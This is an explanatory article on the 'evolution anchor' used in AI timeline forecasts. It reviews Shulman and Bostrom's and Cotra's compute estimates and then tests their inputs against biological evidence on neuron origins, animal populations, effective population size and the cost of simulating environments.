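# Biologists' objections to treating evolutionary history as a compute budget for AI

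## What is the evolution anchor and how is it calculated?

The evolution anchor is an estimate of how much computation animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons appeared. The best-known estimate is about 10^41 operations. Some forecasters use it as a guide to how much computation engineers might need to build AI with human-level abilities. They reason that natural selection produced humans from animals with hardly any brain, so a search of the same size might succeed again.

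A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication on decimal numbers. Here FLOP means a total number of operations, and FLOP/s means the number per second. (Older papers, confusingly, write the rate as "FLOPS".) Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical values called parameters. Engineers train a network by running it on many examples and adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. Training computation is the total FLOP this process uses. The totals are so large that forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

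An organism's genotype is its genetic makeup, and a mutation is a change in that makeup, often a copying error. Fitness is an organism's expected reproductive success in its environment. Through natural selection, heritable variants that raise fitness become more common over generations. Gene frequencies also change at random, most strongly in small populations, which biologists call genetic drift. Drift can eliminate a useful new mutation if its few carriers happen to die young. Someone who treats evolution as a compute budget views this process as a kind of training run, with genotypes in place of parameters and fitness in place of the training score.

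### Evolution as evidence that AI is achievable

People argued that evolution shows AI to be achievable long before anyone tried to estimate how much computation evolution had done. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay he first drafted in 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) reasoned that if nature has evolved something, designing something equally good cannot be impossibly hard. He compared AI with flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. He also pointed out that intelligence had evolved more than once. Octopuses and squid are molluscs, and their large brains and image-forming eyes evolved separately from those of vertebrates. Crows and ravens manage feats of learning with brain regions that, by Moravec's account, mammals do not have.

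The essay also explains how a blind search could achieve so much. Trying every possible assembly of parts takes a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parts. A search that settles small sub-assemblies and then builds with them needs far fewer trials, because the number grows exponentially only with the size of each stage and linearly with the number of stages. For 20 parts with ten options each, exhaustive search needs 10^20 trials, while a search in four stages of five parts needs 4 × 10^5.

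Moravec based his estimate of the computing power AI would need on the speed of a living brain, not on evolutionary history. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations per second, each on a whole million-pixel image. The PDP-10, the standard research computer of the time, took at least 160 seconds to do one, making it at least 1.6 million times slower. Moravec thought closing that gap was much of what AI needed, and wrote, "With enough power anything will fly." John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, doubted it. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that the field's existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he suspected that the computers of 1976 would be enough if programmed well enough. Anyone who uses the evolution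 anchor agrees at least partly with Moravec, because the anchor treats computation as a substitute for ideas.

Moravec made the case again in the book *Mind Children* (1988). The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced it to two premises and a conclusion in *The Singularity* (2010). The first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution could do that, we can produce AI before long, by which Chalmers meant within centuries. He concluded that there will be AI, barring disasters or a decision to hold back. The support for the second premise is that evolution works without foresight, so humans, who have some, ought to be much quicker.

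Chalmers listed several ways to resist the argument, such as claiming that evolution needed an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. To make the disagreement explicit, he reworded the first premise as the claim that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so anyone who believes it took extraordinary luck must reject that premise. This version includes no estimate of evolution's computation. Chalmers thought software was a bigger obstacle than hardware and distrusted forecasts that extrapolate from hardware trends.

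### Problem difficulty and evolutionary algorithms

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom introduced the numbers in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), where they also noted that the appeal to evolution covers two separate arguments.

Shulman and Bostrom called one version of the evolutionary argument the argument from problem difficulty. The argument is that evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it must be "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. If it is non-hard for a blind process, it should not be extremely difficult for engineers, who can use any method they like, so they will probably do it before too long. The step from evolution to engineers is the weak point because it depends on optimism about human ingenuity, which has to be supported by evidence from outside evolution. Shulman and Bostrom added that enough of this optimism makes the evolutionary argument superfluous,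 since clever engineers could then solve even problems that are very hard for evolution.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms is more specific. It claims that computers will soon be fast enough for genetic algorithms to match all the selection in our evolutionary past, and that the results would be comparable. A genetic algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. On this view, engineers need no special insight, only a very large computer, so the argument requires an estimate of how large it must be.

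Both arguments assume that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. This is difficult to establish because observers can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced it.

### Shulman and Bostrom's figure

To estimate the computing power needed, Shulman and Bostrom left out the long stretch of evolution before nervous systems, reasoning that engineers can run a machine on mains electricity and don't need to reinvent the cell's energy supply. This excludes most organisms, since the world holds some 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and other prokaryotes but only about 10^19 insects. They then counted neurons rather than animals, because scoring candidates is usually the step of a genetic algorithm that takes the most compute, and scoring a candidate for intelligence would plausibly require simulating its brain as it develops, learns and thinks.

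Insects supplied most of the neurons. A fruit fly has about 10^5, and assuming the same number for all 10^19 insects gives 10^24. This is deliberately generous, as many of the smaller species may have only a few thousand. Multiplying by ten to include birds, reptiles, mammals and the tiny crustaceans called copepods gives a total of 10^25 neurons alive at any one time. Before agriculture, there were fewer than 10^7 humans with under 10^11 neurons each, so humans contributed less than 10^18 neurons, under a ten-millionth of the total.

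The compute needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much of its workings the simulation has to reproduce. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which realistically reproduces the electrical behaviour of the cell membrane, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide the neuron into many compartments take three or four orders of magnitude more than that, and models that group neurons into larger systems take two or three orders of magnitude less than the very simple model.

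The last input is time. Shulman and Bostrom imagined simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, so the simulation has to run 10^9 times faster than life. Multiplying 10^25 neurons by the operations per second needed to simulate each one in real time, and then by 10^9, gives the speed the computer needs. Multiplying that speed by the roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total number of operations.

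| Detail of the simulation | FLOP/s per neuron in real time | Speed of computer needed (FLOP/s) | Total over the year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems of neurons lumped together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neuron | 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many-compartment neuron | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

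The paper gives a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches the inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too low. The least compute-intensive model, at one operation per second per neuron, gives 10^34 FLOP/s, and nothing in the calculation explains the difference. The range should therefore be 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s.

It is also a range of speeds, which readers can easily mistake for totals. The speeds assume that the run takes one year, which is an arbitrary choice. If the run took ten years, a computer a tenth as fast could do the same total computation.

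In 2012 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were gaining an order of magnitude about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude, bringing a machine like K to 10^31 FLOP/s. That is roughly the low end of the estimate as printed, but a thousand times too slow for the corrected low end. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a straightforward rerun of evolution was far out of reach even with a hundred more years of progress. A cleverer search might avoid many of natural selection's inefficiencies, but they found no basis for saying whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Without such an estimate they could not support the argument from evolutionary algorithms, so they relied instead on the argument from problem difficulty, which does not depend on how much computing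 power is available.

### Cotra's figure

The number that forecasters now quote comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra's method treats computation as a key bottleneck to progress. The forecaster therefore estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, then how soon somebody could afford it. Nobody knows directly how much computation is needed, so Cotra looked to biology for reference points, or anchors.

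For evolution the sum has three factors:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The 10^16 seconds are the time since neurons appeared. Nearly all animals have neurons of some kind, so Cotra dated the first ones to when animals split off from other complex life, about 600 million years ago according to an online database of such splits. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, but a factor of two hardly matters here.

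The other two factors describe nematodes, a phylum of mostly minute worms. A blog post on wild animal populations estimates that there are between 10^20 and 10^22 of them, and Cotra used the middle value, 10^21. She assumed 10^4 FLOP/s per worm. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, so this is a little over one operation per second for each synapse. Multiplying the two factors gives 10^25 FLOP/s for all nematodes.

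Nematodes dominate the total, even though a human brain computes far more than a worm's, because humans have been numerous for only a tiny part of evolutionary history. Cotra used 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain. This is in line with a report on brain computation published by Coefficient Giving, in which Joe Carlsmith judged that rate more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Today's seven billion or so humans would then account for 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, almost as much as the nematodes. But Shulman and Bostrom's ceiling of 10^7 people before agriculture gives at most 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' share, and for nearly all of the 600 million years there were no humans. Cotra thought it likely that animals with tiny nervous systems had been about as numerous throughout that period as they are now. On that assumption, the typical ancestor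 was small and computed very little, so a nematode can stand in for it.

Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP is close to the lowest figure in the table above, 3 × 10^41. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Shulman and Bostrom reached their figure by counting insects and assuming about one operation per second for each neuron, while Cotra counted worms and assumed about one for each synapse. Using the Hodgkin–Huxley model would have raised either estimate by several orders of magnitude. The number of operations assigned to each nerve cell affects the result more than the number of insects or worms, and field biologists cannot determine it by counting animals.

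Cotra treated 10^41 as a rough estimate and gave it a probability distribution many orders of magnitude wide, with a long tail towards lower values. She said she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any of the others. She believed that researchers could improve on evolution fairly easily, for instance with smaller populations or cleaner tests of fitness, which would have justified moving the whole distribution down. She left it where it was, in part because she might have undercounted elsewhere, a trade-off she called "an easy fudge". For the earliest animals, for example, simulating the DNA could take more computation than simulating their few neurons.

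Cotra's hypothesis is that the designs and training methods of 2020 are roughly as efficient as natural selection was, so training a transformative system would take about as much computation as evolving humans did. Engineers could use the 10^41 FLOP to train a huge neural network, or a smaller one on far more data, and she did not suggest that anybody simulate worms. She took the amount of computation from the argument from evolutionary algorithms and, as in the argument from problem difficulty, left the method open.

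### The anchor's place in the 2020 forecast

Evolution was one of six anchors, and it required the most computation. Three of the others started from the human brain's computing speed and assumed a neural network that needs about ten times as much computation. These three differed in what Cotra called the effective horizon, roughly how long a system must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, while learning a new profession might take years to assess. The longer each trial lasts, the more computation training requires.

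| Anchor | Starting point | Median FLOP to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
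| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after hours to years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement is larger still | no estimate | 10% |

The medians refer to the methods available in 2020, and Cotra expected the requirements to fall as algorithms improved. The combined forecast was about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055, which now looks late.

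Cotra set the evolution anchor's 10% weight by subtraction. She estimated a 90% chance that a training run using as much compute as evolution, or less, would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's amount, or less, would be enough. The evolution anchor got the difference. Its weight therefore doesn't reflect direct evidence about how nature's search compares with ours.

There were further reasons for the 90% figure. Machines had already learned to recognise objects and control movement, skills that natural selection had pushed animals to perfect, using a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used. AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train and was the largest training run of 2019. At 10^25 FLOP/s, the world's nematodes perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. An evolution-sized run would be 10^18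 times larger than AlphaStar's, and Cotra doubted that even an expert could say with confidence what such a run would fail to do.

### An upper bound or an estimate

Holden Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when he summarised Cotra's report for lay readers, treats the evolution figure as a loose upper bound. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he calls the evolution analysis "very conservative" because machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection. Even if human brains reason in some way that no current AI can match, he argues, rerunning the whole of natural selection should reproduce whatever makes them special. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he concedes most of the criticisms of Cotra's framework that he has heard and says he does not expect anyone to build transformative AI by blind trial and error.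 But the framework projects that by 2100 it will be affordable to perform as many computations as all animals in history, so he would be significantly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He put the chance of its arriving by that date at about two in three.

In her table, Cotra instead uses the same figure as an estimate, with a 10% chance that the true requirement is near it.

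Objections affect an upper bound and an estimate differently. If natural selection was wasteful and a competent engineer could get the same result for 10^33 FLOP, the bound would still hold, but the estimate would be too high by eight orders of magnitude. An undercount is worse for the bound, because a bound that is too low can't assure us that the compute would be enough. Nuño Sempere's *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* argues that the count does leave out something essential, because nobody can work out what neurons would do without also simulating the world they respond to. Cotra's estimate covers such a wide range that it can tolerate a modest undercount, though less easily than an overcount, because its long tail extends toward lower values.

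The bound could also fail because of luck. Even if the count of operations is exactly right, a second run of evolution of the same size might produce nothing more intelligent than a fish.

Most direct critics of the figure are forecasters, such as Sempere, and Ahuja and Schmidt, who reviewed the anchor in a 2023 forecasting mentorship programme. Biologists mostly dispute the premises beneath it. After hearing Chalmers lecture, Massimo Pigliucci, an evolutionary biologist turned philosopher, complained of a confusion between natural selection, artificial selection and evolution in a virtual world, in a commentary republished by IEET, a technology-ethics institute.

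The 10% weight on the evolution anchor hardly matters to a forecaster who wants only an upper bound. That forecaster has to defend the probability in the last row of the table, that even an evolution-sized run would fall short. Cotra also set this at 10%, though she thought 25% was defensible and could not see how anyone would argue for 50% or more.

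## Are the animal counts and dates in the estimate right?

Biologists can check two of the three factors in Cotra's estimate, the time since the first neurons and the number of animals alive, and both hold up well. The third factor, 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm, could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. A separate objection is that nearly all the animals counted are outside the lineage that led to humans. Excluding them would reduce the estimate far more than any correction to the population figures could.

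### When the first neurons appeared

Cotra's 600 million years come to 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded down to 10^16. Early animals were small and soft and left few fossils, so biologists estimate their age with molecular clocks. A molecular clock counts the genetic differences between living species and converts them into time, with fossils of known age setting the rate. Carlisle and colleagues (*Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, 2024) used such clocks to date the last common ancestor of all living animals to between 613 and 593 million years ago, close to Cotra's date. Eumetazoa, the group that includes jellyfish, worms and humans, followed between 591 and 578 million years ago. Some of the first molecular clock estimates were over 900 million years. Carlisle and colleagues used much the same kind of clock as recent earlier studies and credit their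 younger dates to a revised set of fossils.

That choice of fossils is now in dispute. A molecular clock needs maximum ages as well as minimum ones, and the age of a rock that should contain animal fossils but doesn't can serve as a maximum. One candidate is the Weng'an Biota, a set of microfossils from China. *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* (Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the Kheseen Biota from Mongolia, which has similar microfossils, similarly preserved. Neither contains a definite animal. But the Mongolian rocks formed about 550 to 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed, so the lack of animals at Weng'an is weak evidence that there were none when its rocks formed. Traces of ancient lipids also suggest that animals are more than 635 million years old, though the oldest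 fossil bodies date from only 574 million years ago.

The dispute over when to start the count changes the anchor by less than half an order of magnitude. Starting 574 million years ago gives 1.8 × 10^16 seconds, and starting a billion years ago gives 3.2 × 10^16.

Biologists also disagree about whether neurons evolved once or twice. Sponges have no neurons, and for over a century most zoologists thought they were the first branch of the animal tree. In that case, neurons could have evolved just once, after sponges split off. In 2008 Casey Dunn and colleagues compared genes from 77 species and found that the first branch was comb jellies, which are transparent marine predators with neurons. If Dunn is right, either comb jellies evolved neurons separately from us, or the first animals had neurons and sponges lost them.

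Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* (2026) describes how the argument has gone back and forth since. In 2023 a study of how genes are arranged on chromosomes strongly favoured comb jellies. In November 2025 Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King published a study that cautiously favoured sponges, but Dunn and others found technical errors in it, and Steenwyk and King asked to retract it. Copley (2025), in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, questioned whether the shared gene arrangements behind the comb jelly result were statistically significant.

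Little of this affects the total. If the first animals had neurons, the count starts between 613 and 593 million years ago on Carlisle's dates. If neurons evolved later in our own branch, they had appeared by 591 to 578 million years ago. This assumes that the neurons of jellyfish and of animals like us share one origin, which *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (2025) treats as almost certain. The later start shortens the count by about 20 million years, or 3% of the total.

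### How many animals there are

The range behind Cotra's nematode figure, 10^20 to 10^22, also appears in Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*, which presents its numbers as amateur estimates. The page multiplies 10^5 to 10^8 nematodes per square metre of soil by about 10^14 square metres of productive land to get 10^19 to 10^22 nematodes. It then assumes that the sea floor has a comparable number.

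Van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues (2019) made a much more careful count in *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*. They assembled 6,759 soil samples from every continent, with nematodes counted under a microscope, and trained a model to predict nematode density from 73 maps of climate, soil and vegetation. Adding up the model's predictions across the world's land gave 4.4 × 10^20 soil nematodes, give or take about 15%.

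That is a little under half of Cotra's figure, but it covers only the top 15 centimetres of soil, leaving out leaf litter and the sea floor. In some samples, the extraction method also recovers fewer than half the worms. Doubling the whole census to allow for poor extraction gives 8.8 × 10^20. Reducing Suffering quotes an estimate, drawn from 128 studies, of 9 × 10^19 tiny animals on the sea floor, mostly nematodes. Some places are far more crowded than that implies. Sediment from the four stations in *Different Oceanographic Regimes in the Vicinity of the Antarctic Peninsula* held between 2.8 and 5.5 million nematodes per square metre. If the whole sea floor were that rich, it would hold 1 to 2 × 10^21. The world total therefore probably lies between 5 × 10^20 and 3 × 10^21, which makes Cotra's 10^21 a good guess.

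The assumption that tiny animals were about this common for 600 million years is harder to defend. Van den Hoogen and colleagues found that nematode numbers depend more on soil than on climate, and are highest where the soil has the most organic carbon. For roughly the first hundred million years, hardly any plants grew on land to supply that carbon. Nearly 39% of today's soil nematodes live in boreal forest and tundra, which would have been scarce in warmer ages. But even if there had been no soil nematodes for the first fifth of the period, the total would fall by only a fifth.

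Cotra's decision to count only nematodes matters more. Nematodes outnumber all other animals, but Bar-On, Phillips and Milo found in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) that they make up only about 1% of animal biomass. The heavier animals have bigger nervous systems, and some are also numerous.

Land arthropods are the best-studied case. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, pooled about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites and estimated that there are 10^19 of them, with an uncertainty of a factor of two. Shulman and Bostrom had assumed the same number of insects. But most land arthropods live in soil, and more than 95% of those are mites and springtails, not insects. There are at most about 5 × 10^17 insects, so at 10^5 neurons each they have at most about 5 × 10^22 neurons in total, a twentieth of what Shulman and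 Bostrom assumed.

The same census raises Cotra's estimate because she left out arthropods. A fruit fly's brain has around 50 million synapses, and Cotra assumes roughly one FLOP/s per synapse. At that rate, 5 × 10^17 insects with brains that size would perform 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP/s, more than all the nematodes. Bar-On and colleagues put marine arthropods, mostly crustaceans, at 10^20. If each has a hundredth of a fly's synapses, they add another 5 × 10^25. The world's 10^15 fish add about 10^25, assuming ten million neurons each and a thousand synapses per neuron. Including nematodes, the total is roughly 10^26 FLOP/s, ten times Cotra's figure.

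The synapse numbers for crustaceans and fish are guesses, but biomass gives a rough check on the total. If computation were proportional to biomass, all animals together would perform a hundred times as much as the nematodes. That must be too high, because humans weigh three times as much as all nematodes but perform only 0.7 times as much computation at Cotra's rates. Most animals would perform even less for their weight, since humans have unusually large brains for their size. A total of ten times the nematodes' computation is believable.

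### How much a worm computes

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s for the worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. By Shulman and Bostrom's list of the compute that different neural simulations need, simulating the worm would take 300 to 3,000 FLOP/s with neurons lumped together, 3 × 10^5 with a very simple model of each neuron, about 4 × 10^8 with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, and at least 3 × 10^11 with a many-compartment model. Cotra's figure falls between the first two.

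The wiring diagram is not enough to determine which of these to use. One operation per synapse per second makes sense for a neuron that fires about once a second, but most of the worm's neurons signal through smoothly varying voltages instead of the all-or-nothing spikes typical of a human brain. A program that updated all 7,500 synapses a hundred times a second would need nearly 10^6 FLOP/s. But the worm mostly crawls, feeds and avoids harm, and a program that did these things equally well might need far less than 10^4 FLOP/s. Many soil worms are also inactive for part of the year.

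This uncertainty damages Cotra's forecast less than its size suggests. Her figure for the human brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, also works out to one to ten operations per second per synapse. If that rate is a hundred times too low for worms, it may well be too low for people, in which case the anchors based on the human brain would rise along with the evolution anchor. The comparison between the worm and human figures is probably more reliable than either figure alone.

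The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Cotra's value | Plausible range | Change in the total (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the first neurons | 10^16 seconds | 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^16 | +0.3 to +0.5 |
| Nematodes alive at once | 10^21 | 5 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^21 | −0.3 to +0.5 |
| Animals other than nematodes | left out | up to nine times the nematodes' FLOP/s | 0 to +1 |
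| FLOP/s per nematode | 10^4 | 300 (lumped) to 4 × 10^8 (Hodgkin–Huxley) | −1.5 to +4.6 |

With Cotra's 10^4 unchanged, the first three rows together give a total between 9 × 10^40 and 4 × 10^42 FLOP. If anything, they raise her estimate, by at most about one and a half orders of magnitude, which is small compared with the width of the distribution she put around 10^41. Using the Hodgkin–Huxley model for nematodes alone would raise the total to about 7 × 10^45 FLOP.

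### Counting only our ancestors

Cotra uses a nematode as a stand-in for the "average ancestor", but living nematodes are not our ancestors. By Carlisle and colleagues' dates, the last population from which both nematodes and humans descend lived between 582 and 569 million years ago. No genetic change selected in nematodes since then has been passed down to us.

Our own lineage had far fewer members. At any time it consisted of one species, or a few closely related ones, and its population fell as its members grew larger, to fewer than 10^7 humans before agriculture.

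Population geneticists would also ask for the effective population size. This is the size at which an idealised population, where every individual has the same chance of leaving offspring, would show as much genetic drift as the real one. It is usually well below the head count, partly because some individuals leave many offspring while most leave few, and partly because numbers fluctuate. Over several generations, the effective size is roughly the harmonic mean of the yearly or generational counts, which gives the most weight to the smallest counts. If a population is a million for nine generations and falls to a thousand for one, its average size is about 900,000, but its effective size is 10 ÷ (9/1,000,000 + 1/1,000), or about 9,900.

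Geneticists can estimate the effective size of the human population from DNA. In a population at equilibrium, the share of DNA sites at which two randomly chosen genomes differ is about 4 × N × μ, where N is the effective size and μ is the mutation rate per site per generation. Two human genomes differ at about one site in 1,000, and μ is about 1.25 × 10^−8, so N is about 20,000. The eight billion people alive today therefore have about as much genetic variation as an equilibrium population of 20,000 would.

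The gap between head count and effective population size tends to be widest in the most abundant species. Head counts vary enormously from one species to another, but genetic diversity varies much less, a mismatch geneticists call Lewontin's paradox. Buffalo (2021), in *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, estimated head counts across many animal species to measure the mismatch, and concluded that natural selection cannot explain it. Using effective size instead of head counts would therefore cut the nematodes' numbers heavily as well as ours.

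An ancestors-only total requires assumed populations because nobody can count extinct ancestors. The values below are round numbers, and only the effective size in the last row comes from genetic data. The FLOP/s figures assume about one operation per synapse per second, except the human figure, which is Cotra's 10^15.

| Stage of the human line | Duration (seconds) | Head count | Effective size | FLOP/s per animal | FLOP by head count | FLOP by effective size |
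|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sea animals, to 520 million years ago | 2.5 × 10^15 | 10^15 | 10^7 | 10^4 | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Fish and early land vertebrates, to 220 million | 10^16 | 10^10 | 10^6 | 10^10 | 10^36 | 10^32 |
| Early mammals, to 60 million | 5 × 10^15 | 10^9 | 10^5 | 10^11 | 5 × 10^35 | 5 × 10^31 |
| Primates, to 2 million | 2 × 10^15 | 10^7 | 10^5 | 10^13 | 2 × 10^35 | 2 × 10^33 |
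| Humans and near relatives | 6 × 10^13 | 10^6 | 2 × 10^4 | 10^15 | 6 × 10^34 | 10^33 |
| Total | about 2 × 10^16 | | | | about 2 × 10^36 | about 3 × 10^33 |

The total by head count is nearly five orders of magnitude below Cotra's, and making any one row ten times larger would raise it less than tenfold. At 2 × 10^36 FLOP, the evolution anchor would fall between her medium-horizon anchor, at 3 × 10^34, and her long-horizon anchor, at 10^38, so it would no longer be the largest.

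The effective-size column needs more caution because it reflects how little of the computation was open to selection when drift was strong, not how much computation took place. An animal that survived mostly by luck still ran its brain all its life, and anyone simulating it would have to run that computation too.

The estimate would be lower still if it covered only the last 10 million years. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) cites the forecaster Ege Erdil's view that every ability relevant to general intelligence arose in that period, though he was arguing about luck rather than animal counts. A population of a million apes and humans over that period, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s each, comes to about 10^35 FLOP. But that budget would be enough only if an engineer started with something as capable as an ape.

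The ancestors-only objection follows from textbook population genetics, but it seems to have played little part in the debate over the anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt's list of published criticisms does not include it, or anything else about effective population size. They spent only about three hours looking and were not surveying biologists, so a biologist may have made the point elsewhere. A commenter on the forum version of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* came close to it, doubting that the worms mattered much and preferring to count human-sized creatures.

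### Whether the other lineages belong in the sum

The obvious reply is that the other lineages were parallel trials. A genetic algorithm has to score every candidate, including those that leave no descendants, because nobody knows beforehand which will succeed. Similarly, someone who buys lottery tickets until one wins has paid for the losing tickets too. Six hundred million years ago, nothing distinguished our ancestors as the ones whose descendants would build computers, so counting only their line relies on information that would be unavailable in a blind search.

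I find no way around this for an upper bound.

A blind rerun of evolution would have to simulate the failures too, so an upper bound on compute should include them. Forecasters have more reason to leave some out of a best estimate, because engineers can abandon a hopeless design early.

How many animals to drop depends on which lineages had a real chance of evolving high intelligence. Nematodes have stayed tiny for hundreds of millions of years and look like poor candidates. Vertebrates and the relatives of the octopus look much better. Yet leaving out every invertebrate barely changes the answer. If fish were always about as common as they are now, their 10^25 FLOP/s over 520 million years (about 2 × 10^16 seconds) comes to about 2 × 10^41 FLOP, twice Cotra's total. The estimate falls substantially only if it follows one line of descent through that period and ignores all its cousins.

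A second reply is that other animals were part of the environment that shaped our ancestors, as predators, prey, parasites and competitors. Even worms had some influence. Van den Hoogen and colleagues estimate that soil nematodes breathe out carbon equivalent to about 15% of fossil-fuel emissions. This is a weaker reason for counting their neurons, because a simulation could replace the worms with a formula for how quickly soil releases carbon, using very little computation. If everything that shaped the environment must be counted, that would also include plants and bacteria, which have no neurons.

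## Must bodies and environments be counted as well as neurons?

Cotra's total covers only neurons. In 2022 Sempere and another critic, Jennifer Lin, objected that neurons respond to a world, so rerunning evolution would also require computing that world and the bodies through which animals sense it and act on it. This is a sound objection to an upper bound, which has to include all the computation required. How much the bodies and world add to the total depends on how detailed the world must be, and nobody has worked that out. Other ways of counting have given totals from 2 × 10^40 to 10^60.

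### What a simulated world would cost

Sempere accepts that rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans. He is sympathetic to the anchor and wanted the estimate to be right. His example in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Training it requires computing the position on the board as well as the network. Similarly, a worm's neurons fire in response to chemicals, touch and temperature, so a simulation has to supply these. The extra computation can be trivial, though. A Go board has 361 points and the game has few rules, so updating the board takes almost no computation compared with running the network.

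Jennifer Lin (2022), in *a review of the bio anchors report*, made a similar case. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, a rerun needs a world that resembles the Earth's changing habitats, bodies that connect brains to that world, and as wide a range of possible brain designs as evolution explored. Lin thought the simulation could take up a significant fraction of the total compute but gave no figure. She did not expect it to hold AI back, because virtual reality was already good.

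Sempere suggested two reference points for simulating an environment: the video game Minecraft and a whole planet simulated as finely as meteorologists simulate the atmosphere. Minecraft needs a machine capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running such a machine throughout animal evolution would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, while running a supercomputer used for atmospheric simulation would take 4 × 10^29. Adding even the larger figure to the 10^41 FLOP estimate would have a negligible effect, because it is eleven orders of magnitude smaller.

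But neither a global weather model nor Minecraft simulates anything a worm could live in. The weather model's grid cells are kilometres across, while a nematode lives among grains of soil. A computer running Minecraft usually renders the world for one player.

In the comments on Sempere's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how detailed a simulated environment could be without changing Cotra's estimate. She allowed 10^25 FLOP/s for the animals, so adding 4 × 10^24 for their surroundings would leave the total unchanged when rounded to the nearest power of ten. Spread over the Earth's 5 × 10^14 square metres, that addition allows about 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre. A square ten metres on each side would get 10^12, roughly the speed of a high-end graphics card, which Kokotajlo thought was probably enough for detailed physics. Engineers could reduce the computation further by simulating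 a smaller planet and concentrating computing power where the animals were.

Kokotajlo also saw the main difficulty, which is that the same allowance provides only about 4,000 FLOP/s per worm when divided among 10^21 nematodes instead of square metres. Giving each worm the computing power of a modest graphics card, 10^11 FLOP/s, would raise the total by seven orders of magnitude, to 10^48 FLOP. He preferred to leave out the worms and allow one card for each of about ten billion human-sized creatures.

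Leaving out the worms' environments undermines the estimate, because worms supply nearly all of the 10^41. A worm with nothing to sense or eat isn't undergoing selection for anything. If worms matter too little for their environments to be simulated, their neurons shouldn't be counted either, and the total should fall to whatever the larger animals contribute.

A worm's world could still be far simpler than a graphics card's output, since a worm senses so little. Ahuja and Schmidt considered simulating only what humans, or our ancestor with the sharpest senses, could detect. They noticed that this leaves out the microbes and other organisms that affected our ancestors unseen. The simulation would also have to include things that no animal could yet detect. Light carried the detail needed to form images long before any animal had an eye that could form one, and natural selection would not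 favor such eyes in a simulation that left out this detail.

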